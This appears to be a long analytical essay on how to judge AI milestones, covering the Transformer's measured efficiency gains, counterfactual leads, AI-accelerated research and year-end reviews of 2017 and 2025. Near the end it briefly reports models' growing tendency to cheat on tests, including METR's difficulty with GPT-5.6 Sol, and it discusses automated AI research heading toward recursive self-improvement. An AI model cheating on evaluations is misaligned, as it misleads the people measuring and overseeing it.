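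**Developers can scale up a new input.** Before reasoning models, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. Reasoning models also improve when they spend more computing on each answer. Chollet and colleagues identify another such method as the main theme of 2025: the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to a single problem. Developers can keep increasing a new input after the old ones become too expensive to increase, which may make the trend steeper rather than cause a single jump.

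The new input may run into diminishing returns, however. The o3 preview needed 172 times the computing, or about seven doublings, to cut its failure rate on the semi-private puzzles by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. A system can also use more computing just to make more guesses, as the brute-force programs of 2020 did, and a score that rises with the number of guesses isn't evidence that the system understands the problem any better.

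**A job goes from impossible to routine.** This test matters most to employers and governments. AI passes it when people routinely hand it a task that no system could do a few years earlier. For example, some software engineers now leave whole programming tasks to AI agents.

For AI to do a job routinely, it must be able to do the job at a reasonable price. ARC Prize's estimates of the o3 preview's cost on its cheaper setting range from about $27 to $200 a puzzle, whereas a person would do one for about $5. The o3 preview could solve the puzzles, but it was not yet worth paying for. AI can also take over a job because the job changes rather than the AI, as when an insurer replaces handwritten letters with a form that software can read.

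A job can become routine through a difference in degree alone, as bookkeeping did when the software's mistakes became ten times rarer. Whether anything new happened inside the model doesn't affect a forecast of when firms will automate bookkeeping, but it matters a great deal when forecasting whether the same model will soon run the firm. The other tests are a better guide for that second forecast.

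## Asking what the event changed

An advance can be genuine, early and new in kind but still change little if another team was about to make it anyway. To judge what an event caused, we have to compare what followed with what would have followed without it. We can't observe that alternative history, but we can improve our estimate by asking which ingredient produced the result, how long others would have taken to get there, and whether the result sped up later AI research.

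### Which ingredient did the work

*AI Generations* (2025), an overview of AI's history, names algorithms, computing power and data as three ingredients of progress. If an advance came mainly from cheaper chips, someone else would probably have made it soon, because everyone's chips were getting cheaper. An advance that needed a new idea might have come much later.

AlexNet, whose measured improvement was smaller than its reputation suggests, combined all three ingredients. The ImageNet contest supplied more than a million labelled photographs, and AlexNet's creators trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Their method was mostly old, since researchers had been building convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, since the 1980s. They added newer techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training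 so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. AlexNet therefore looks mainly like an old method that finally had enough data and computing power.

Credit can't be divided into percentages among ingredients that only work together. If AlexNet needed both the photographs and the graphics cards to win, removing either one would have made it lose. Each then seems to account for the whole win, and the shares add up to 200%.

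Researchers can still hold the goal fixed and measure how much one ingredient improved. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of calculations needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Faster chips can't explain that drop, because they reduce the time the calculations take but not the number needed. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would have become about 11 times faster over the same period.

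The estimate comes from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's paper *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which also describes an older review by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and other kinds of computation. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. She considered these figures optimistic, partly because people notice the problems where progress is fast.

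### The Transformer

The Transformer, the network design behind most large language models, was more clearly an advance in method when Google researchers published it in 2017. Its main predecessor for language, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer compares the words with one another directly, through a mechanism called attention, so a computer can process a whole passage at once during training. Translation systems already used attention alongside networks like the LSTM, and the Transformer dropped the word-by-word reading.

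Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much such innovations contributed. They started with ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one component at a time and measure how much more computing a model needs to predict text equally well. Most of the components they tested, such as the rule for adjusting the learning rate, saved less than half of the computing. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over an LSTM gives a predicted saving of 21.7-fold, but a model with all of them achieved only 7.9-fold. Combining the gains reported in individual papers will therefore overestimate total progress.

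They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes to see whether the gap between them depended on scale. It did:

| Point of comparison | Computing an LSTM needs, relative to a Transformer |
|---|---|
| An easy target for predicting text | 7.9 times |
| A harder target | 29 times |
| Computing budgets typical of 2017 | about 77 times |
| Computing budgets typical of 2023 | 352 times |

The last figure is for an early Transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues obtained it by extending the trend far beyond their experiments. They estimate that all the innovations they studied made training 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. Because the gains multiply, counting doublings is a sensible way to compare them. The switch to the Transformer accounted for about 8.5 of the 11.7 doublings, or 72%. Another 16% came from a change in how developers divided their computing between larger models and more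 training text. Everything else in the study accounted for the remaining 12%.

These shares are less certain than they look. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion. If the difference between the two designs' scaling trends was up to 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain would range from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even under the more favourable of two versions of this check. The Transformer and the rebalancing still account for most of the gain across that range. A more serious objection is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. They also didn't run experiments on training data, and an earlier study estimated the total gain at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

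If the result is roughly right, the Transformer mattered more after 2017 even though nobody changed its design. Its advantage grew because companies kept spending more on computing, by a factor of about 4.1 a year for notable models. If training budgets had stayed at the level of the smallest experiments, the Transformer would have been a useful improvement but probably not a historic one. The investment and the design each made the other more valuable, so it is hard to divide the credit between them, as it is with AlexNet's photographs and graphics cards.

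The measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same later improvement, which doubles efficiency at every size. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Measured algorithmic efficiency can therefore rise by 63% in a year even if nobody invented a new algorithm that year.

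### How soon someone else would have done it

The counterfactual lead is how much later the same advance would have come without the event. For many discoveries it is probably short. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Merton thought that many discoveries seem to have only one discoverer because the others dropped their work when they heard that someone had finished first. So someone else may have been close to a discovery even if no rival is known.

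Reasoning models are a recent example. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. This gap of about four months isn't a good estimate of OpenAI's counterfactual lead, because DeepSeek could learn from OpenAI's success. Once o1-preview was out, every rival knew that training a model to reason at length was possible and improved its results. They no longer had to divide their effort among this idea and a dozen others that might fail.

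For example, a hypothetical rival with a 10% chance each month of finding the method unaided would take ten months on average. If news of OpenAI's success raised that chance to 25%, the rival would take four months on average. An observer who saw a four-month gap would underestimate the lead by six months.

But the counterfactual lead ends when any rival succeeds, and there was more than one. If five independent teams each have a 10% chance of succeeding in a given month, the chance that at least one does is 41%, and the first success takes about two and a half months on average. In that case the four-month gap overestimates the lead. We can't tell which error is larger without knowing how many teams were working on the idea and how far they had got.

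Their work before the announcement is better evidence, since the announcement couldn't have influenced it. Pathways AI's *Glimpses of AI Progress* (2025) notes that researchers had been trying for years to make variations of the idea work. With so many people trying, another success may have been close, but years of failure also suggest that the problem was hard. Dated code, drafts and internal test results would help show how close others were, though companies rarely publish them.

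The answer also depends on what counts as the same advance. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched o1-preview's ECI score five months later without using the same kind of reasoning, so o1-preview's lead in general ability may have been short even if its lead in method was long.

R1 was not the first model of its kind, but it may still have been an important cause. According to Pathways AI, the R1 paper revealed the core idea. DeepSeek gave its model problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarded it for correct ones, and the model learned to test ideas and correct its own errors. Any laboratory could then start from the published method. What R1 changed therefore depends on when someone else would have published the method, which could have been much later than when someone else would have discovered it.

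### Whether it speeds up AI research

Most advances bring later ones forward by no more than their own counterfactual lead, but a tool that speeds up AI research keeps saving time for as long as people use it. Most arguments for a Singularity depend on this effect becoming very strong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the end point of this process, when an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

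Amdahl's law applies to research as it does to any other job. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall result is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Take a project that used to last 100 days. AI makes 40 days' worth of the work ten times faster, so that part now takes 4 days. The other 60 days remain, and the project takes 64 days, which is only about 1.6 times faster. The table gives the result for other shares:

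| Share of the work that AI speeds up | If that share goes ten times faster | If that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 40% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

In the top rows, better AI barely helps unless it can also take on more of the work. Anthropic has already had this problem, with human code review becoming the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder.

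The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, which may make it too pessimistic. If coding takes almost no time, they can write ten versions of an experiment and run the best one. The formula may also be too optimistic, because faster coding doesn't produce more chips to run the experiments on.

The counterfactual lead matters here too. Suppose a new model makes all AI research 20% faster, but an equally good one would have come out four months later. During those four months researchers do 4.8 months' worth of work, so the model brings later advances forward by 0.8 months, or a little over three weeks. Estimating how long people would have waited for the next model therefore helps in judging claims that a particular one "changed everything".

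Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose a counterfactual test in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They count AI agents as automating most of a laboratory's internal research and engineering if giving up the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This test is easier to imagine than to run, but managers could estimate the answer, and a company could withdraw AI tools from randomly chosen teams for a month.

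### The measurements of 2026

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and concluded that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

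Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. However, the index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.4 times faster. The speed-up could be smaller if some of that work is extra tasks that nobody would have done before, or larger if AI also helps with the work it doesn't lead. For example, if 90% of the work went 2.25 times faster, research overall would go twice as fast.

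Outsiders can't check the records behind the index. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky.

OpenAI made a related claim the same month. In a post called *Research acceleration*, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The goal concerns what a system can do, so reaching it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research goes as a result. OpenAI also both defined the goal and measured whether it had met it.

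The most direct estimate so far came in November 2026 from METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to AI research had probably caused most of the acceleration.

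A doubled pace does not mean that AI made research twice as fast, because other things, such as more computing power, could also have sped up progress. METR specified only that AI was responsible for a majority of the added pace. If the share was 60%, for example, progress without AI would have been 1.4 times as fast as before. AI raised that to 2 times, so it sped up research by a factor of about 1.4 (2 ÷ 1.4).

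The finding also depends on models that the public hasn't seen. Mowshowitz explains that someone with data only on released models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. That argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Trend calculations use public scores, so they can miss a slope change at the frontier for months.

METR's conclusions are more independent than those of a company measuring itself, but readers can't verify them because Anthropic redacted much of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. McCandlish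 agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Other figures from 2026 sound larger. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several of them:

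| What rose | Who measured it | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | about 8 times |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates of their productivity with Claude | Anthropic | about 4 times |
| Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity with AI | METR | 1.4 to 2 times |

Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, its staff thought they were four times as productive, and its models' capabilities improved roughly twice as fast. These numbers cover different periods, but Amdahl's law would lead us to expect the gains to shrink in this order, because writing code is only part of an engineer's job and engineering is only part of what makes models better.

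The staff estimates are also unreliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines one of Anthropic's risk reports, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A trial METR published in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower. The review also warns that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, so anyone waiting for full automation would miss the change.

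### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. But Cunningham and colleagues show that if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, progress could slow down even with AI doing all the research. They ask whether AI progress would be *self-sustaining*, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing.

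In their model, it would be if this product is greater than 1:

return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because estimates suggest that the efficiency of algorithms and the effort going into them have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the ECI and put the effect of better algorithms at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. There is almost no direct evidence on how much research effort better AI adds, so they calculate how much it would have to add. They get 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one ECI point better than the last would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

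They then compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If productivity rose fourfold, as the staff estimate, it rose by about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), well short of the 15% threshold.

The product is then a little under 0.6. When algorithms improve by 1%, the better AI leads to a further improvement of almost 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and so on. These shrinking gains add up to a little over 2%. Feedback of this strength could therefore double the pace of progress without making it self-sustaining. METR's later finding of a twofold pace is consistent with this calculation and doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

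Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough, and changing two of its inputs shows why. One is the staff's estimate, which they think is very likely too high. The other is the growth of algorithmic efficiency, for which they also cite a newer estimate of tenfold a year. The table gives the product for each combination, if research effort still triples each year:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | AI doubled productivity | AI quadrupled productivity |
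|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 times a year | 0.6 | 1.2 |

With the highest values of both, the feedback would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If the same progress took more effort, the return to research and every number in the table are lower. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit of each extra point to rise over time, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

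Even self-sustaining acceleration might not last, because AI will probably improve some parts of model training more than others. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing, and AI nearly eliminates the computing used by one, training becomes at most twice as efficient. Progress then stalls unless AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and think that easily checked abilities may accelerate before the broader ones that most of the economy depends on.

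The Transformer's history suggests a further limit. If the best algorithms only bring gains with a lot of computing, AI researchers could invent better ones faster than companies can build the data centres to exploit them, and a shortage of chips would then hold back capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they offer another explanation for the pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found. Developers may have produced algorithms that work best at large scales because they expected to have more computing every year. If chips became the constraint, human or AI researchers might start looking for algorithms that need fewer chips.

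## Why year-end lists of milestones mislead

Most reviews of a year appear in December or soon after, when its events have had little time to change anything. A reviewer can therefore get every fact right and still rank the events badly. Hindsight, changing ideas about intelligence, and the way news reaches reviewers can also distort a list.

### What reviewers noticed in 2017

Many people now regard the Transformer as the most important AI advance of 2017. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that "without transformers I don't think we'd be here now". *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced it, came out in June 2017, so people writing year-end reviews had about six months to notice it.

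WildML's *AI and Deep Learning in 2017* (2017), a long review by Denny Britz, did mention it. But Britz thought the biggest success story was probably AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the world's best Go players. He summed up 2017 as the year of frameworks, software libraries such as PyTorch that researchers use to build neural networks. He also gave a separate section to evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program through random variation and selection.

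Britz gave the Transformer one sentence, in a section that began with speech synthesis. He accurately explained that the new design dropped the older kinds of network and achieved state-of-the-art results with a fraction of the training computation. He also saw a broader move away from networks that take a long time to train. He mentioned the paper again in a list of six research projects, and it was the only one he didn't describe.

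The same list includes a network that learned to recognise the sentiment of Amazon reviews, although it was trained only to predict the next character. Today's language models learn in much the same way, by predicting the next piece of text. So Britz's list of side projects included two of the main ingredients of ChatGPT five years before ChatGPT appeared.

He also had good reason to be cautious about new designs. His review described research in which properly tuned LSTMs, the Transformer's predecessors, outperformed more recent models. Some of the evidence for the Transformer's importance also didn't exist yet, because its advantage over LSTMs grew as companies spent more on computing.

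Other reviewers did no better. *2017 Year in Review, 2018 Prognoses, Semi-supervised learning, CTC networks* (2018), an issue of the language technology newsletter NLP News, doesn't mention the Transformer, although Google had developed it for translation. The newsletter recommended Britz's review but endorsed another writer's choice of domain adaptation, which means getting a model trained on one kind of data to work on another. Less than five years before ChatGPT came out, it also reported that Facebook was closing its virtual assistant, M, and described this as part of a larger trend of voice assistants displacing text-based chatbots.

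TOPBOTS opened its list of a dozen breakthroughs with AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) instead tracked measures of activity, such as conference attendance and investment in start-ups, and of technical performance, such as how well computers understand images. An index like this can register a new network design only after the design has raised a score or attracted people and money.

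These are only a few reviews, and their record is mixed. The most detailed one identified the right paper and described its main advantage, but gave far more space to software libraries.

The reviewers who put AlphaGo or AlphaZero first may not have been wrong, either. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, learned from the results of games it played against itself. DeepSeek's R1 (2025) learned from problems whose answers a computer could check. The methods differ, but both depend on practice at tasks where success is easy to verify. Someone revising the 2017 list might have moved AlphaGo down in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and back up in 2025.

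### Hindsight

Waiting a few years reveals more of an event's effects, but it also makes it harder to remember how uncertain those effects once were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on this problem. In one, people read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and then judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Fischhoff didn't tell one group how the war had ended. He told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had happened, so three of them received false information.

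| Outcome | Average estimate of people who weren't told any outcome | Average estimate of people told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

People who believed a given outcome had happened rated it 15 to 23 points more likely than people who didn't know the outcome. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they hadn't been told the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates.

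The Transformer's success looks obvious now, but even one of its inventors didn't expect it. Noam Shazeer jokes that he might have worried more about the order of the authors' names if he had known how famous the paper would become.

Hindsight bias can also distort the odds calculation. Suppose an event had a 60% chance of happening if transformative AI arrives early and a 30% chance if it arrives late. Seeing it happen should raise a 20% estimate of early arrival to 33%. But if someone makes the calculation a year later, and knowing the outcome adds 20 points to both chances, she compares 80% with 50% and her estimate rises only to 29%. If she comes to believe the event was bound to happen either way, her estimate doesn't rise at all.

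Statements from the time partly protect against hindsight. Britz, for example, wrote that people had thought Go would remain out of reach for a couple more years. That is better evidence of how surprising AlphaGo was than anyone's memory today, though Britz was also writing after the victory.

### The AI effect

People often stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which researchers call the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. The AI effect removes events from lists of milestones, while hindsight can add them, because anything that came before a known outcome may seem to lead up to it.

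Competition mathematics is a recent example. In 2025 several AI systems reached gold-medal level in major contests. Raschka (2025) listed this among the year's surprises in *The State Of LLMs 2025*. He had not expected it until 2026. Gavin Leech, who helps produce a yearly survey of AI safety research, wrote that people would have to stop using contest problems as a hard test because AI had solved them. He added that this meant less than people had expected, because contest problems are less varied than they seem. A model can therefore solve a new one by working from similar problems it has seen.

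Leech may be right, and downgrading a milestone is sometimes fair. People learned from chess programs, for example, that chess doesn't require general reasoning. But someone can say the same about any task after a model succeeds at it, so the claim needs its own test. If a model solved contest problems only because they resemble one another, it should do much worse on problems that don't.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, comes close to such a test. Leech reported that the best single-attempt score on it rose from 4% to 12% during 2025. At that point, a skeptic could have cited the 12% as evidence that contest results revealed little about harder mathematics. But OpenAI reported in its September 2026 launch announcement that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a corrected version of the set. The contest results now look more like an early sign of wider mathematical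 ability than they did in late 2025, though they are still little evidence about work outside mathematics.

### What lists leave out

An item on a list usually needs a name, a date and an announcement. Many important developments lack at least one of these.

**Unreleased models.** The OpenAI system that reached gold-medal level in 2025 was an experimental model that the public couldn't use. Leech thought this might be the first time the most capable model had gone unreleased for about five months.

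Important releases can get little notice at first. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, came out in February 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the year month by month, and his entry for February mentions the Claude 3.7 model but not Claude Code. He first mentions Claude Code in May, when OpenAI released a competitor. He explains that Claude Code began as one employee's side project and that he took a while to notice that something was happening. Yet he opens his review by naming it as one of two things that show how far AI had come by December.

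The price per token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) usually falls in steps that don't make much news. Leech notes that GPT-5 cost a quarter as much per token as GPT-4o had the year before. Such drops are also easy to misread. GPT-5 often used more than four times as many tokens, so an answer could cost as much as before, or more.

**Many small gains.** Raschka lists a dozen changes that researchers made to GRPO, the training algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. One filters out problems from which the model can't learn anything. None of the changes would make a headline, but he found that they had a huge effect, and with some of them in place he no longer had to keep restarting his training runs from earlier copies of the model. Ten independent improvements of 10% each make a process 2.6 times as efficient, which is more than a single breakthrough that doubles its efficiency.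 Gundlach and colleagues found that such gains overlap in practice, but a list that contains only the breakthrough may still miss much of the progress.

Publicity distorts the apparent importance of the items that do get onto a list. DeepSeek's R1 caused a drop in the stock market, partly because of reports that V3, the model it was built on, had cost about $6 million to train. Mowshowitz and Raschka both point out that this figure covered only the final training run, not salaries or earlier experiments. Mowshowitz judged DeepSeek to be about eight months behind the leading American companies. DeepSeek released several better models later in the year, but none attracted as much attention.

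GPT-5, by contrast, disappointed people because they had expected a jump. Mowshowitz found it a clear improvement that didn't live up to the hype, and he thought officials in Washington took it as a sign that AI wouldn't advance much further. But on the ECI, GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend line for reasoning models.

A verdict can even depend on its publication date. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025), published on 9 October, said that OpenAI retained a narrow lead. In November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and at the end of December Mowshowitz considered Opus 4.5 clearly the best model available. Both judgments may have been right at the time.

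### Four reviews of 2025

Reviewers with different interests can describe the same year very differently. Raschka writes textbooks on building language models, Benaich is an investor, Mowshowitz follows AI news and policy week to week, and Leech wrote his review to accompany a survey of safety research.

| Reviewer | Main developments of 2025 | Main doubts or complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Leech | The shift from larger models to reinforcement learning; useful coding and search agents; the discovery that bad behaviours go together in current models | Test scores exaggerate progress, and skills may not carry over to other tasks |
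| Mowshowitz | DeepSeek R1; Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.5; American policy on selling chips to China; OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company | Public debate misread R1 and GPT-5 |
| Raschka | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems; DeepSeek R1; more computing per answer; the use of tools such as search engines | Developers chase benchmark scores |
| Benaich | Reasoning models; agents with tools and memory; giant data centres; growing revenue; AI in science; national strategies | Announced data centres aren't yet operating ones, and reliability on long tasks is uncertain |

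The four reviewers agree most about the technical change, and all of them count reasoning models among the year's most important developments. Three explain that developers improved these models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions, mostly to mathematics and programming problems, and learns from the ones that succeed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be, because the reviewers read the same announcements and probably one another's work.

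They disagree more about how to interpret the progress. Mowshowitz called it "mind bogglingly impressive and fast", but thought many people missed it because it was incremental and they had expected even more. Raschka saw no sign of a slowdown, and thought the main lesson was that progress came more from many separate improvements than from any single breakthrough. That is a reason to distrust lists of milestones. Benaich considered open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers credible alternatives for reasoning and coding, whereas Mowshowitz emphasised how far behind DeepSeek remained. These judgements are compatible, because a model can be good enough for most customers and still be eight months behind.

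Leech and Raschka also interpret GPT-4.5's disappointing results differently. The model, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was reportedly much larger than GPT-4 but improved too little to justify its cost. Raschka concluded that making models larger was no longer the most sensible way forward by itself. Leech thought greater size would probably still work, but that spending on reinforcement learning was about 30 times more efficient at the time. Another writer replied to Leech that few of the chip systems available in 2025 had enough memory to run or further train such large models efficiently, so the obstacle might disappear as companies installed newer ones. These explanations imply different forecasts, but readers can't tell which is right from a list that includes GPT-4.5 only as a failure.

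### Was progress in 2025 faster than the trend?

Leech set out arguments on both sides of this question. In his case against, he first noted that developers used far more computing for their largest models than they had a year earlier, but that smaller models with better later training apparently outperformed them. Reinforcement learning made up for the shortfall, but it uses computing inefficiently, so developers can't keep increasing it at the same rate. After two years of trying, it was still unclear whether practice on checkable tasks made models much better at tasks that a computer can't check.

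Leech then looked for signs that AI was speeding up its own development. The scenario AI 2027 had predicted that the leading company would start to pull ahead of its rivals by late 2025, because its better AI would supply better ideas and training data. Instead, OpenAI and several competitors were at about the same level. He considered this weak evidence that AI wasn't yet contributing much to AI research.

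Leech bases his case for faster progress mainly on the ECI, METR's time horizon and ADeLe, three measures that he distrusts less than the others. ADeLe rates a model's cognitive abilities by how rare they are among people, so about one person in 1,000 has an ability at level 3. The ECI was rising linearly and the time horizon exponentially, while growth on ADeLe seemed to be slowing from faster than exponential to linear. But Leech found that progress on these measures in 2025 was about as fast as in any earlier jump, or faster. He added that the public was probably not seeing the best systems, since companies served cheaper versions of their models to save money.

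He also tried to divide the apparent progress by its source. He thought it reasonable, with low confidence, to give a fifth of it to each of these:

- real improvement in general ability
- contamination, when test questions or close copies of them get into the training data
- "benchmaxxing", or training a model to do well on a small set of test examples
- "usemaxxing", or training it to do well on a narrow set of practical tasks
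- cheating by people

If a benchmark score rises by 30 points, this split attributes only 6 of them to general ability. But no measurement supports the figures, and the size of each equal share depends on the number of categories. If Leech had counted cheating as a kind of contamination, the share for general ability would have been 25%. The split also understates how much users gained. Someone who works on the practical tasks that developers trained for benefits from usemaxxing as much as from general ability, so for her the useful share would be 40%.

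Leech concluded that AI had become "much more impressive but not proportionally more useful". It had improved a lot at what developers had deliberately worked on, including programming, vision and benchmarks, but not hugely at anything else. He cited a Federal Reserve estimate, based on workers' own reports, that generative AI saved 1.4% of all working hours. He didn't consider the estimate strong, because it used year-old data and assumed that work done with AI was as good as other work.

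A programmer objected that this badly understated the change in his field. In 2024, he wrote, models made things up so often that they couldn't do much. A year later he hardly typed code any more. He described what he wanted, ran the result and asked for changes. He compared this to moving from assembly language, in which programmers write individual machine instructions, to a modern programming language, a change that took 40 years. He also argued that economic statistics lag, because programmers had only begun to build products this way.

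Another reader suggested an explanation consistent with both views. AI may have become good enough to be useful for programming in 2025 while still approaching that point for other kinds of work. Leech agreed that programming was an exception. This exception matters a lot to anyone interested in the Singularity, because programming is a big part of AI research.

Whether skills carry over from checkable tasks to other tasks was harder to settle. Leech guessed that less than 10% of the improvement did. One reader guessed that a model would need 3 to 10 times as much practice on checkable problems as on the task itself to improve by the same amount. Both could be right, since the two guesses use different measures.

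A second reader mentioned that Claude had become better at playing Pokémon, apparently without training on it. Leech suspected that developers train for any much-discussed test, but said he would change his mind if the company explicitly denied training on Pokémon. Someone then found such a denial on the page where the games are broadcast, and Leech accepted it.

### How these judgements look after 2026

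Leech's judgement that AI wasn't yet doing much for AI research is now his most outdated. By November 2026, METR thought that AI's contribution to research had probably caused most of a recent acceleration. But METR measured that acceleration against a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, which covers most of the year Leech reviewed, so he may have been right about 2025 even though it would have been wrong to assume that 2026 would be similar.

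Two of his worries proved justified. He had warned that models' growing tendency to cheat on tests would make it harder to estimate their abilities, and METR later had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. He had also suggested that progress might be "going dark", happening in models the public couldn't see, and METR's evidence for the acceleration came partly from such models.

Raschka's complaint about benchmark scores looks even stronger after OpenAI's audits of two leading coding tests. He also predicted that much of the benchmark progress in 2026 would come from better tools and more computing per answer, and less from the models themselves. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this prediction only in part. OpenAI's memory features added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score, but Astra was already 55 points ahead of Sol without them, so on that test the newer model seems to have contributed more than the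 software around it. Some of those 55 points may come from more computing per answer.

The ECI record kept rising at about the same rate after GPT-5, so people who took that model as a sign that progress was ending were mistaken. Astra's success with unfamiliar games is evidence against sceptics who doubt that skills carry over, but nobody has produced an equally clear result for work in which success is a matter of opinion.

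The dispute over usefulness is the hardest to judge because later figures from Anthropic support both sides. Its engineers' code output rose eightfold, which fits the programmer's account, but its staff estimated only a fourfold gain in productivity. The most visible output therefore grew much faster than the benefit, which is close to what Leech had said about 2025.

### Waiting before ranking

The simplest remedy is to rank events later. Some scientific conferences do this with test-of-time awards. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, usually honours a paper from about ten years earlier. In December 2017, when Britz was writing his review, it honoured a 2007 paper by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht on a faster way to train an older family of algorithms. In 2022 it honoured the AlexNet paper. If the conference keeps this interval, it will consider the papers of 2017 in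 2027.

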